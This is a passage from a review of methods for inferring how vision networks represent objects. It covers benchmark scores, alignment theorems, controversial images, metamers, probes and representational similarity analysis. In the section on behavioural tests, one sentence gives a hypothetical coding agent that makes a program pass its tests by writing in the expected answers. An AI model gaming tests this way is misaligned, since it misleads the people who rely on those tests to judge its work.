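where the n displacements Δₜ come from S′. They call this direction consistency. It is 1 if every displacement follows the direction exactly and around 0 if the two are unrelated. To test a direction on its own kind of image, they leave the tested pair out of the average. They compare each result with one for random pairs of images, and count the direction as shared only if it fits significantly better. The fragmentation score is the share of comparisons between different kinds that fail this test.

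Within each kind of image, every encoder had a detectable direction from two to three. Between kinds, only 46.9 per cent of the comparisons passed. Three encoders illustrate the range:

| Encoder | Consistency within a kind | Consistency between kinds | Comparisons with no shared direction detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.45 to 0.59 | 0.03 to 0.05 where detected | 8 of 12 |
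| CLIP | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0 of 12 |
| SigLIP | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.17 to 0.54 | 0 of 12 |

Sonthalia and colleagues call the supervised transformer's pattern "fragmented linearity", meaning that there is a consistent direction within each kind of image but little or no direction shared across kinds.

An encoder can have a fragmentation score of zero and still use more than one direction for the four kinds. Dividing the consistency between two kinds by the consistency within the kind being tested gives a rough estimate of the cosine between their directions. For CLIP, the direction from fingers has a consistency of 0.08 on dots, while the dots' own direction has 0.51. The ratio is about 0.16, so the two directions are about 80 degrees apart. SigLIP's directions for dots and computer-generated scenes are closer, at about 45 degrees.

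Encoders with more consistent directions within each kind also tended to have more consistent directions between kinds. Across the 46 encoders, the rank correlation for the change from two to three was 0.68, so the two measures put about 84 per cent of pairs of encoders in the same order. The correlation was also positive for the nine other changes tested, such as clean to dirty and young to old, and ranged from 0.38 to 0.89 over all ten. Part of this correlation is arithmetical, because less noisy displacements within each kind raise consistency between kinds even if the angle between the directions stays the same. But SigLIP's values within kinds are only about 50 per cent higher than the supervised transformer's, while its values between kinds are several times higher, so its directions really are closer together.

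The trend may be due as much to training data as to the encoders' strength. The captions used to train CLIP and SigLIP can use the word "three" for both fingers and dots, whereas a classifier trained on object categories has no comparable reason to connect a written 3 with three fingers. The visual change also varies, since a third dot is an additional object, while turning a 2 into a 3 alters the shape of one symbol. Separate directions might therefore mean that an encoder lacks a general concept of number, rather than that it has a fragmented one. Directions were shared much more often for changes that look similar in every kind of image. A direction from dog to horse passed 99.3 per cent of comparisons between styles such as photographs and sketches, whereas one from dry to wet passed only 18.3 per cent.

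Sonthalia and colleagues liken their finding to the FER hypothesis but leave the encoders' internal mechanisms out of scope. They measured only the final embedding, and a shared direction there does not establish that the encoder uses a shared computation. CLIP could detect three fingers and three dots by separate means and still give them similar embeddings, because its training rewards agreement with the captions. Similarly, the two sides of the retrained skull network's output match, although its hidden units treat them differently. Separate directions do not establish separate computations either, because a single mechanism for number could produce different displacements if other things changed along with the number. The measure also does not detect entanglement, since it does not test whether moving an embedding from two towards three changes anything else. A direct test for FER would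 be to find the units an encoder uses to count fingers, disable them, and check whether it could still count dots.

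## How far can harder tasks and better-chosen images narrow the possibilities?

Many different networks can draw the same skull, but far fewer can identify a thousand kinds of object in photographs that were not in their training data. If those few networks are similar internally, we could learn something about a network's representation from a good score on a hard enough test. This is the strongest argument for behavioural evidence, and theorems have supported it since August 2026.

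### Fewer solutions to harder tasks

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call the idea the contravariance principle. They count task A as harder than task B if every network that solves A can also solve B, so the networks that solve A are a subset of those that solve B. For example, naming photographs and passing at least 50 of the 72 anagram pairs is harder than naming photographs alone. Adding the anagrams rules out the supervised ViT-B/16, which passed only 17 pairs.

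Cao and Yamins admit that this part is a tautology. Their substantive claim is that the remaining networks will probably be similar in the ways that matter for the task, though they call this a heuristic and do not claim that any task has a unique solution. Their main evidence is that networks trained only to label photographs predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, which would be a strange coincidence if the task did not constrain the networks' intermediate stages. They conclude that researchers should use realistic, difficult tasks from the start, because simple ones, such as telling two shapes apart on a grey background, have too many unrelated solutions.

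*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, argues that a few very different solutions leave more variety than many nearly identical ones. So even if harder tasks reduce the number of solutions, experiments are needed to determine whether they make networks more alike.

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested whether harder tasks narrow the possibilities, using 3,400 small recurrent networks. In one task, each input channel occasionally carried a +1 or a −1, and the network had to keep reporting the most recent of these values for every channel. Adding channels made the task harder in almost exactly Cao and Yamins's sense. For each version of each task, they trained 50 networks from different random weights to the same level of error.

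In all four tasks, more channels made the networks' dynamics, or how their activations changed over time, more alike. The networks also behaved more uniformly on trials twice as long as those in training. But their weights became less alike, and a standard measure of representational similarity did not follow the same pattern as the dynamics. Huang and colleagues regard the results as confirming the principle, but they support it less strongly for representations, in the sense that matters here, than for dynamics.

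Similar solutions might also reflect the training method more than the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a training method that penalises each new network if its activity is linearly related to that of earlier ones. The new networks solved the same tasks with a different representational geometry and encoded the relevant variables less linearly. Some did better under difficult new conditions. These were classic laboratory tasks, much easier than object recognition, so harder tasks may allow fewer alternatives. Still, the experiment shows that agreement among networks trained in the usual way is poor evidence that a task permits only one kind of solution.

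### When agreement between layers forces units to match

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove results about pairs of networks that solve the same task. They compare the totals that a layer's units compute before ReLU, or a smooth relative of it called softplus, acts on them. If z_A(x) is the list of totals in a layer of network A for input x, that layer is weakly aligned with a layer of network B when

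z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a for every input x in the task.

The matrix T and the list a must be the same for all inputs, and T must not lose information. The layers are strongly aligned if each unit in A has its own partner in B that responds to the same things, meaning that the partner's total is always a fixed multiple of the A unit's total. Exact duplicates count as one unit. Weak alignment allows B's units to be arbitrary mixtures of A's.

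In the two input-copying networks, network A's hidden units hold x₁ and x₂, and network B's hold x₁ + x₂ and x₂. These layers are weakly aligned, but they are not strongly aligned because x₁ + x₂ is not a multiple of either input. If we add ReLU and another layer to each network, the output of A's first unit bends where x₁ = 0, and the output of B's first unit bends where x₁ + x₂ = 0. The next layer only takes weighted sums of these outputs, so it cannot move the bends. If both bends affect the next layer, the two networks cannot also be weakly aligned there.

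A bend has no effect if no input in the task crosses it, or if the unit's outgoing weights are all zero. Yamins and Nayebi call a unit's axis "used" when neither exception applies. With only positive inputs, for example, none of the hidden units in A or B switches off, so their axes are unused and the networks can remain mixtures of each other. By the weak–strong equivalence theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every used axis in the earlier layer of one has a distinct match in the other.

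Task difficulty enters through a number m(ε), the smallest number of used axes with which any network of the given architecture can bring its error on the task down to ε. If A achieves that error and its layer has d units, the theorem gives

share of A's units with a match in B ≥ m(ε)/d.

Suppose a layer has 768 units and no network could do the task as well with fewer than 600. Then at least 78 per cent of the units must match. Requiring a lower error can raise this minimum, m(ε), but never reduce it, so better performance can strengthen the guarantee.

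This theorem assumes weak alignment at two layers, whereas the "zippering" theorem assumes it only at the final layer and works backwards. It requires each earlier layer to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit is redundant and the functions computed by different units can be told apart. If two minimal layers feed the same function into the next layer, they must compute it from the same units, because any difference would show up after the nonlinearity. The same reasoning applies one layer further back, and so on towards the input. There are exceptions, such as blocks of layers that together do nothing, but Yamins and Nayebi prove that these have measure zero among all possible weights.

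The theorem is compatible with the altered networks of Braun and colleagues, because duplicate units and units with no outgoing weights make a layer non-minimal, and rescaling a unit does not affect strong alignment.

### Do large image encoders meet the conditions?

To apply the zippering theorem to two large pretrained encoders, one would have to establish every condition in the table.

| Condition | Does a large encoder meet it? | Could a benchmark score establish it? |
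|---|---|---|
| The task needs most of the units in each layer | Plausible, but nobody has measured it | No, the score gives the error but not m(ε) |
| Every layer is minimal | Unknown | No, idle or duplicate units leave the score unchanged |
| The final layers agree up to a linear map on all the task's inputs | Perhaps nearly, for networks trained in the same way | No, the score only compares labels with the right answers |
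| The weights avoid the exceptional set | Probably, but training does not draw weights at random | No |

Yamins and Nayebi suspect that real networks use a moderate or high share of their units, because the layers of ResNet and ViT-Base are narrow relative to the variety of images they handle, and because language models keep improving as they get larger, so the extra capacity seems useful. However, a network can use all 3,072 units of a layer even if a different network could do the same task with 500, and the formula with m(ε) uses the lower number. Researchers could instead count the used units in a particular network, since the theorem matches all of them, but they would have to look inside the network. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating m(ε) by narrowing layers, removing units and retraining.

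The final-layer condition is also much stricter than equal accuracy. Two networks can both label an image "wolf" even if one scores wolf far above every other category and the other scores it barely above fox. If all the scores from both networks are available, a researcher can fit a linear map between the two sets and test it on new images. This gives far more information than a benchmark result, but it is still behavioural evidence and covers only the tested images.

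Real networks will agree only approximately, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version that allows for error. It limits how much a mismatch at the final layer can grow back towards the input, using a constant for each layer. If that constant were 2 for each of ten layers, the bound on the squared error would grow by a factor of about a million. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants for any real architecture, so it is unclear how closely the final layers would have to match.

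For transformers, the theory predicts matching attention heads and matching units in the small networks that process each patch's list of numbers. It predicts only weak alignment in the lists that pass from layer to layer, so the individual numbers in those lists have no special meaning.

Even if two networks met every condition, this would show only that they resemble each other. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP could match unit for unit because both recognise the wolf by its outline, or because both recognise it by pointed ears at the joins between tiles. A researcher would need to already know how one of them works to conclude anything about the encoding.

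### Dimensions shared by 162 models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, measured how much existing models have in common. They gave 162 models the same 22,248 photographs of objects and recorded the activations in each model's second-to-last layer. They then calculated how similar each model's activations were for every pair of photographs, and summarised these similarities with 50 dimensions per model. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might give high weights to photographs of animals, and another to photographs of red things.

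They then paired each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model and averaged the agreement, correcting for chance. On this universality score, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means every model has the same dimension. The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model agree at about 0.84, so the most widely shared dimensions reached nearly two thirds of the practical maximum.

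Volunteers judged what the photographs with the highest weights on each dimension had in common. They found no common theme in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions and 4 per cent of the most universal ones, which mostly grouped objects by kind. The models therefore share much that people can recognise. But the dimensions peculiar to one model contributed as much to its similarities between images as the shared ones did, so a large part of each representation is specific to that model.

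Better performance did not explain which models had more universal dimensions. This counts against a simple version of contravariance, on which the best models should have the most in common. It does not contradict the theorems, because these models learned different tasks and nobody has shown that their layers are minimal. The shared dimensions also tell us little about configural shape, since two models can both group wolves with other animals while one recognises them by their fur and the other by the arrangement of their parts.

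### Picking the right model out of twenty

One can draw up a list of candidate networks and ask which of them produced some behaviour, rather than how many networks could have. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how well this works when the right answer is known. They used a task in which people see three photographs and choose the odd one out. A public collection holds millions of these choices, for photographs of 1,854 objects.

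A vision model can do the task too. If S_bc is the similarity of its activations for photographs b and c, the probability that it picks a as the odd one out is

p(a) = exp(S_bc/τ) / [exp(S_ab/τ) + exp(S_ac/τ) + exp(S_bc/τ)],

where τ controls how random the choices are. Researchers usually let each model adapt to the human data first, by multiplying its activations by a matrix W that makes its choices as similar to people's as possible.

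Avitan and Golan adapted 20 models in this way, using 4.5 million human choices, and set τ so that each model's choices were as variable as people's. They then used one model to generate artificial choices. They fitted a new W for each of the 20 models, including the one that generated the choices, to part of the artificial data and checked which model best predicted the rest. They repeated this 600 times for each of 18 amounts of data, with every model taking a turn as the generator.

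Guessing would identify the source model 5 per cent of the time. The procedure succeeded in fewer than 20 per cent of the simulations with a few thousand choices to learn from, fewer than half with 100,000, and still fewer than 80 per cent with 4.2 million. When Avitan and Golan added ten more models, the success rate levelled off near 70 per cent. In that larger set, the winning model had the right broad type of architecture, convolutional network or transformer, only 70.3 per cent of the time.

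The errors were systematic. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 was often chosen as the best match when another model had produced the data. Giving every model the same number of adjustable values did not help. The errors arose mainly because adapting to human choices had made the models' similarity patterns more alike, and the models that had to change most were the hardest to identify.

The theory of weak alignment suggests why this would happen. If one model's activations are an invertible linear mixture of another's, a suitable W can undo the mixture, and the two adapted models make identical predictions. Only the penalty on large changes to W could then favour one over the other. Avitan and Golan found that less flexible versions of W made the source easier to identify but predicted human choices less well. Without adaptation, a large vision transformer predicted 53.7 per cent of people's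 choices and the CLIP model 47.8 per cent. With a full matrix, they reached 59.3 and 59.6 per cent, so the transformer's lead disappeared.

These results are a serious warning for anyone who infers how people represent objects from the model that best fits their behaviour, especially as the brain is never one of the candidates. They matter less for testing a network one has access to. Its outputs lack human variability and need no adapting, so a few images would probably be enough to distinguish it from 19 known alternatives. It is harder to rule out every other way the network could encode a wolf, because nobody has a complete list.

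### Testing for a strategy instead of a score

Avitan and Golan chose their photographs at random and suggest that images selected to expose differences between models would do better. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make a more general case for such tests. They write about AI agents that act over many steps and set image classifiers aside as static systems, but their central definition applies to both.

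A score fails to identify a property, such as the strategy a system follows, if two systems can have the same score but differ in that property. A behavioural test fills the gap if any two systems that differ in the property also get different results on the test. For example, two coding agents may both make a program pass its tests, one by repairing the fault and the other by writing in the expected answers, but their edits would differ. Cherep and colleagues also cite research on walking robots in which a simple rhythm generator with no sensors rivalled trained controllers on the usual benchmarks. Sensor noise badly affected the trained controllers but had no effect on the rhythm generator.

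The same approach could test whether a network passes object anagrams by looking only at the four middle tiles. A researcher could replace the other twelve with plain grey. A network that used only the middle tiles would give the same answers as before, so frequent changes would rule out that strategy. Unchanged answers would be less conclusive, since a network that uses the whole layout might still recognise the animal from the four that were left.

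### Images on which models disagree

Designing such a test by hand requires guessing where two strategies will diverge. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed having a computer find the images. An image scores high when two models confidently give it different labels. The computer either searches a large collection for high-scoring images or adjusts an image's pixels to raise its score. At least one of the models must be wrong about the resulting image, and people's answers can show which.

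An image altered to fool one model may fool a second in the same way, in which case it doesn't help tell them apart. Controversial images avoid this problem because researchers design them to make the two models respond differently.

Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, showed how much the choice of images can matter. They compared six networks with the same architecture but different training as models of how similar two faces look to people. Neither random pairs of faces nor pairs chosen to cover a wide range of similarity clearly showed which network was best, although people's judgements of the second set were very reliable. On controversial pairs, which are designed to make the networks' predictions disagree, a network trained to infer the settings of a computer graphics model from a picture of a face predicted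 people's judgements significantly better than the other five. Golan and colleagues describe controversial images as a magnifying glass for differences between models, and warn against treating accuracy on them as an absolute measure of how good a model is.

A later study, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), examined 16 layers in each of six face networks. Layers of different networks predicted similar patterns of dissimilarity for random faces, but for controversial faces each layer's predictions were clearly distinct from those of every layer in the other networks.

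Separating the candidates does not guarantee that any of them is right. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a test of four networks that resist adversarial attacks, which some researchers hoped would make them see more as people do. The test used 1,008 images, three for each combination of two networks and two categories, and the networks disagreed as intended on all of them. None of the four agreed with people significantly more often than chance. Some participants may have been guessing, which would make their answers hard for any model to predict. But the images contained object-like forms, and in the published examples the networks gave their preferred category an average probability of 0.99 against the alternative.

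For configural shape, one could build a network that scores only the middle tiles and another that scores only the outline, then search for images on which they disagree. Testing a network such as SigLIP on those images would show which of the two it resembles more, though it might not resemble either closely.

### Images that a model treats as the same

Researchers can also look for different images that a model does not distinguish. Vision scientists call two physically different stimuli metamers if people cannot tell them apart. A model metamer produces nearly the same response in a model as a target image, although the two may look nothing alike. A program usually makes one by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the model's response matches. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues found that people often could not recognise the metamers of natural images made from trained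 networks.

Object anagrams are already close to being metamers for an order-blind network, and they show why a metamer for one model can fail for another. A network that records both the contents and the position of every tile can distinguish the wolf from the elephant. But if that network represents two images identically, the order-blind network does too.

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) measured this asymmetry in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*. They took 80 image classifiers from 15 architecture families, such as ResNet and ViT, and fitted each one to brain scans from eight people, separately for each person and for each of two visual areas. This gave 1,280 models that predict brain activity from an image. For each of 600 targets (a photograph paired with one person and one brain area), they made one metamer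 per family, an image for which the family's models predicted almost the same brain activity as for the photograph. They then tested all 9,000 metamers on the models of every family.

Ono and colleagues scaled the error so that 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the typical difference between predictions for two unrelated photographs. The average error was 0.087 within the family that had produced the metamer and 0.413 in other families. Models fitted to the same brain data therefore ignored noticeably different changes to an image. The pattern was highly reproducible across different target photographs, so quirks of individual images are unlikely to explain it.

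The finding concerns classifiers combined with a fitted prediction of brain activity, so it does not directly show what the original classifiers ignore when they label a photograph. Matching the classifiers' own scores instead could show this. If a metamer made from a photograph of a wolf had the legs in a different place but the same scores, that would be good evidence that the network's answer did not depend on the legs' position, at least for that photograph.

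### Networks that no image can separate

None of these methods can distinguish two networks that differ internally but give the same scores for every possible image. No image is controversial between them, and if one network gives two images the same scores, so does the other. Both networks will pass a harder task or both will fail it. Choices simulated from their scores would be equally probable under either network, so a recovery experiment could do no better than chance at identifying which one had produced them.

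If two networks give identical answers but encode a wolf's shape differently, no test based on outputs (B in Cherep and colleagues' terms) can identify the encoding. Dependence on the arrangement of parts, however, is defined by how a network's answers change when the parts move. Two networks with identical answers must therefore share it, and enough well-chosen images can provide strong evidence for it.

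The zippering theorem avoids this limit only by adding assumptions about the inside of the network. If both networks are minimal and not among the theorem's exceptions, identical outputs mean that their units must match. But adding idle units to one network would make it non-minimal without changing its outputs, so behaviour alone cannot confirm that the theorem applies.

Metamers can sometimes narrow the possibilities further, because a researcher can match the activations of a hidden layer instead of the final scores. Suppose one network carries a photograph's brightness into its hidden layer and cancels it later, while an equivalent network discards brightness at once. Dim and bright copies of the same wolf photograph are then metamers for the second network's hidden layer but not for the first's. This comparison requires reading the activations, so it is no longer a purely behavioural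 test. It also cannot distinguish the hidden layers of the two networks that copy their input, because each layer is an invertible mixture of the other, so any inputs that match exactly in one also match in the other.

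## What can be learned from a network's activations?

No test of outputs can distinguish networks A and B, which both copy their input, but their hidden activations differ visibly. Activations therefore provide evidence of internal differences that benchmarks cannot detect. This evidence is hard to interpret, because a network like ResNet-50 produces millions of activations for one photograph, and researchers have to reduce them to something they can understand. They often do this with a probe, which tests for a property they chose in advance, or with representational similarity analysis, which compares how alike the activations are for different images.

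### Reading a property with a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a layer contains information about which way a wolf is facing. We collect photographs of wolves labelled "left" or "right", run them through the trained network and record the layer's activations h₁, h₂ and so on for each. We then fit a linear probe, which computes

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and answers "left" if s is positive and "right" if it is not. Only the probe's weights w and the constant b change during fitting, while the network stays as it was. Finally, we test the probe on new photographs. If half of them face each way and the probe is right 90 per cent of the time, the layer contains information about direction that a weighted sum can extract, at least for photographs of this kind.

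Probing every layer shows where a property becomes easy to read. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) applied probes for visual cues throughout several vision-language models. Just after the models had turned the image patches into lists of numbers, the probes were right only 13 to 32 per cent of the time. Their accuracy peaked late in the vision encoder or early in the language model. Colour cues remained hard to read at every depth, although the pixels contain them, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that information is absent.

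To show that training made a property readable, researchers also have to compare the trained network with an untrained one of the same design, because a probe may succeed on both. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied small networks that received 32 binary inputs. One property they looked for was the value of a single input, which a linear readout could recover with at least 98 per cent accuracy from the second-to-last layer of an untrained network with random weights.

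### A similarity matrix for three images

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't require choosing a property first. Take three images: a wolf, an elephant made from the same tiles, and a second wolf made from different tiles. Suppose an early layer and a late layer of an invented network each have three units, with these activations:

| Image | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
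| Wolf 1 | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 0) |
| Elephant, same tiles as wolf 1 | (4, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 4) |
| Wolf 2, different tiles | (0, 3, 4) | (4, 3, 0) |

To get the cosine for wolf 1 and the elephant in the early layer, we multiply the activations unit by unit and add up the products, which gives 12 + 12 + 0 = 24. We then divide by the lengths of the two lists, which are both 5, to get 24/25 = 0.96. Doing this for every pair gives the early layer's similarity matrix:

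| | Wolf 1 | Elephant | Wolf 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Elephant | 0.96 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Wolf 2 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 1 |

The diagonal is always 1 and the two halves mirror each other, so only the three numbers above the diagonal are needed. In the late layer they are 0.48, 0.96 and 0.36. The two images with the same tiles have the most similar activations in the early layer, while the two wolves do in the late layer.

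The second step is to compare the matrices. The correlation between the two sets of three numbers is −0.14, so the layers organise the images quite differently. Real analyses use many more images, and 50 images give 1,225 pairs. RSA compares only the matrices, so it doesn't have to match one network's units with another's. Researchers can therefore use it to compare networks of different sizes, or a network with a brain.

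### From shared tiles to shared category

Doshi and colleagues compared the three kinds of pairs in this example in real networks. They used 60 pairs with the same tiles and different animals, 60 with different tiles and different animals, and 60 with different tiles and the same animal. They matched the first two kinds by category, so a wolf and an elephant made from the same tiles were matched with a wolf and an elephant made from different tiles. They measured the cosine for each pair at every layer.

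In EVA-CLIP G/14, which passed 56 of the 72 anagram pairs, images with the same tiles were the most alike in the early layers. Just past the middle of the network, images of the same animal became more alike than images of different animals. By the later layers, they were also more alike than the anagram pairs. In the final layers, images of different animals were about equally similar whether or not they shared tiles. In ResNet-50, which passed 12 pairs, images with the same tiles were the most alike in every layer, and sharing a category made only a slight difference at the end.

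Doshi and colleagues summarised the pattern with two differences:

tile influence = cos(same tiles, different animals) − cos(different tiles, different animals)

category influence = cos(same animal) − average cos(different animals).

In the invented network, tile influence falls from 0.60 to 0.12 between the layers, while category influence rises from −0.18 to 0.54. Across the real networks, CSS correlated positively with category influence (0.80 in the last layer and 0.83 in the second-to-last) and negatively with tile influence (−0.70 and −0.57).

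Part of the correlation in the last layer is almost automatic, because in an ImageNet classifier that layer contains the category scores, and a network that labels two wolves correctly will usually give them similar scores. The results for DINOv2 are more informative because it learned its features without labels. Across the eight DINOv2 networks in the collection, the correlations with CSS were 0.94 for category influence and −0.86 for tile influence. With so few networks, the 95 per cent interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.70 to 0.99, even if we treat them as independent.

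The analysis adds to the score by indicating roughly where in EVA-CLIP the similarities stop following the tiles, which no label can show. It also shows that the grouping by animal begins many layers before the final decision, which makes it less likely that the network passes only because of some peculiarity of that decision.

Category similarity does not show how a network encodes shape. A layer could have nine units, one for each animal, each with an activation of 1 for its own animal and 0 for any other. Its category influence would be 1, the highest possible with non-negative activations. But a standing wolf and a sleeping one would produce identical activations, whichever features the network had used to recognise them, so the layer would contain no information about a wolf's shape beyond the fact that it is a wolf. Researchers could separate category from shape by adding pairs of wolves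 in very different poses and pairs of different animals with similar outlines.

### Readable but unused

Networks can also encode information about shape that has little effect on their answers. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained linear probes on activations for the cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, some to classify shape and others texture. Probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers identified the shape correctly 77.9 per cent of the time and the texture 65.6 per cent. But AlexNet's own labels in the original cue-conflict test matched the texture more often than the shape.

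The probes' accuracy on shape then fell through AlexNet's final layers, and also when ResNet-50 averaged its last grids. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification stage removes shape information. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) likewise distinguish what a network encodes from what it outputs. They found that most of a convolutional network's shape information was in its last few layers, and that the network learned most of it in the first few passes through the training data. Neither result shows that the information is configural, since a probe could identify the cat from its ears alone.

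*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. Probes could read the count accurately from the final layer's activations for patches containing objects, but those activations no longer affected the answer. Activations in the middle layers did affect it, although the count was hard to read from them. A researcher who chose the layer where probes were most accurate would have missed the activations that affected the answer.

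Examining a probe's weights doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements in a language model into features. Removing the features closest to the probe's direction seldom changed the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen for both their closeness and how active they were changed it 17.6 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often. The result covers one probe in a language model, but the reasoning applies to vision, because a probe's weights depend on which activations predict the label and not on what later layers do with them.

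### Strong signals and weak ones

A network can use two properties equally well even when far more of its activity reflects one of them. Lampinen and colleagues created such a case by training small networks to output both an easy property, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The second is hard because changing any one of the four inputs reverses the answer. After training, the networks got both properties right on new inputs, and both outputs depended on the same second-to-last layer.

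The researchers then measured how much of the variation in that layer's activations each property explained. According to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy property explained over 50 per cent and the hard one about 5 per cent. Changing the activations along the direction for either property could reverse the network's answer about that property without affecting its answer about the other, so the network used the weaker signal too.

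The order of learning explains part of the imbalance. Networks learn the easy property first, and training them on the hard one first reduced the imbalance. The hard property, whether a sum is odd, can also be computed through several combinations of intermediate steps, which produce different activations. Training the hard property first and counting every pattern of its four inputs eliminated the imbalance.

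Methods that treat large variation as a sign of importance can miss properties that a network computes. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two principal components with the most variation, the network reported the easy property perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard property. RSA was also misleading. Networks trained on both properties looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard properties looked less like one another than like networks trained on easy ones.

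The strength of signals such as shape and texture in a vision model depends on the architecture and the task in ways that are hard to predict. In experiments with coloured, textured objects, ordinary convolutional networks favoured colour, the easiest property to learn. ResNets favoured shape, although they too learned colour first and shape last. When the images contained three objects and the networks also had to compare two of them, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape.

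The same problem limits what we can conclude about ResNet-50 and the anagrams. Suppose its activations for an image had two independent parts, one of length 3 that identified the tiles and one of length 1 that identified the animal. An anagram pair would share only the first part, so its cosine would be 0.9. Two wolves made from different tiles would share only the second, giving 0.1, and two images with nothing in common would have a cosine of 0. This is much like ResNet-50's actual pattern, yet a linear readout of these hypothetical activations could name every animal correctly. ResNet-50's low CSS shows that its own last layer usually fails to do so, but training a probe on some anagrams and testing it on others could show whether the information is there. Similarly, EVA-CLIP's final layers might still contain information about the tiles, even though tile similarity no longer has a visible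 effect.

### Different features, similar matrices

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of networks to rely on different features of an image. They trained one copy of VGG-16, a convolutional network, to sort small, ordinary photographs into ten categories. They trained other copies on the same photographs with one pixel altered in a position that indicated the category. These networks classified the altered photographs perfectly but did no better than chance without the pixel, so they had learned nothing useful about the objects in the photographs.

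The researchers had positioned the pixels to reflect the ordinary network's similarities, so if it treated cats and dogs as similar, the pixels for cats and dogs were close together. They adjusted the layout until the distances between pixels had a rank correlation of over 0.90 with the ordinary network's distances. On the altered photographs, the similarity matrices of the two kinds of network matched almost as well as those of two ordinary networks. When the positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's similarities, the match was much weaker.

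The comparison used only five images per category, chosen for being typical, which probably made a close match easier. One might also object that no real dataset contains such a carefully arranged pixel, but the last experiment partly answers this. It used pixels placed by hand according to a simple hierarchy, with faces near bodies and all living things far from objects. The resulting networks matched brain scans of people looking at the original images as well as an ordinary network did. Many real features follow a hierarchy like this. Wolves resemble cats more than they resemble ships in their fur, outlines and often backgrounds, so a network that relied on any one of these features could produce a similar matrix.

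Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show that such coincidences explain the published matches between networks and brains. But testing with different images can reveal such coincidences. On photographs without the pixel, all the pixel-dependent networks matched the ordinary one poorly. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) calls for more studies that manipulate images in theoretically motivated ways. The anagrams do this by separating tiles from categories, which normally go together, so they are better material for RSA than ordinary photographs.

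### Equivalent codes, different matrices

RSA can also exaggerate differences. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) begins with a layer of four units that encodes a direction on a circle. The units' preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the input, with negative values replaced by zero.

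If four units have preferred directions of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the inputs 0 and 90 degrees produce the activations (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), whose dot product is 0. Turning all four preferred directions by 45 degrees changes these activations to (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), whose dot product is 0.5. In both cases, a linear readout can recover the input exactly from the differences between the activations of opposite units. Neither arrangement has an advantage on a task that treats all directions alike, but the two inputs appear unrelated in the first similarity matrix and fairly similar in the second.

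Adding units reduces the variation in normalised similarity, from 0.5 with four units to about 0.025 with 16 that respond just as broadly. But the variation returns when the units respond more narrowly, and in some training runs a layer of 15 units ended up with only four distinct or active ones.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten character. Among those with 15 active units, the similarity of a network's activations for two fixed rotations had a correlation of 0.76 with how far its preferred directions had happened to turn, while its reconstruction error had a correlation of only 0.03 with that turning. The more two networks differed in turning, the lower they scored on a standard measure for comparing matrices (correlation −0.91). Networks that reconstructed the character equally well could therefore have quite different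 activations.

It is unclear how much this affects ordinary vision models. For rotated copies of one image, the similarity matrices of a ResNet, a newer convolutional network and a DINOv2 model all varied with the starting angle. The researchers present this only as proof that the effect can occur, because they did not show that the different starting angles were functionally equivalent for those models. Photographs usually show their subjects the right way up, so a model trained on them may treat some orientations differently.

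### What the measurements are good for

None of these critics wants to abandon the methods. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that a difference between matrices may be what a researcher wants to find, for example when asking whether each unit encodes one property or a mixture. Dujmović and colleagues write that their results are "not an indictment of RSA per se". They object to inferring similar mechanisms from similar matrices. Inferring similar functions from similar matrices also needs support, and Braun and colleagues consider it reliable only when other constraints force the matrix to be unique.

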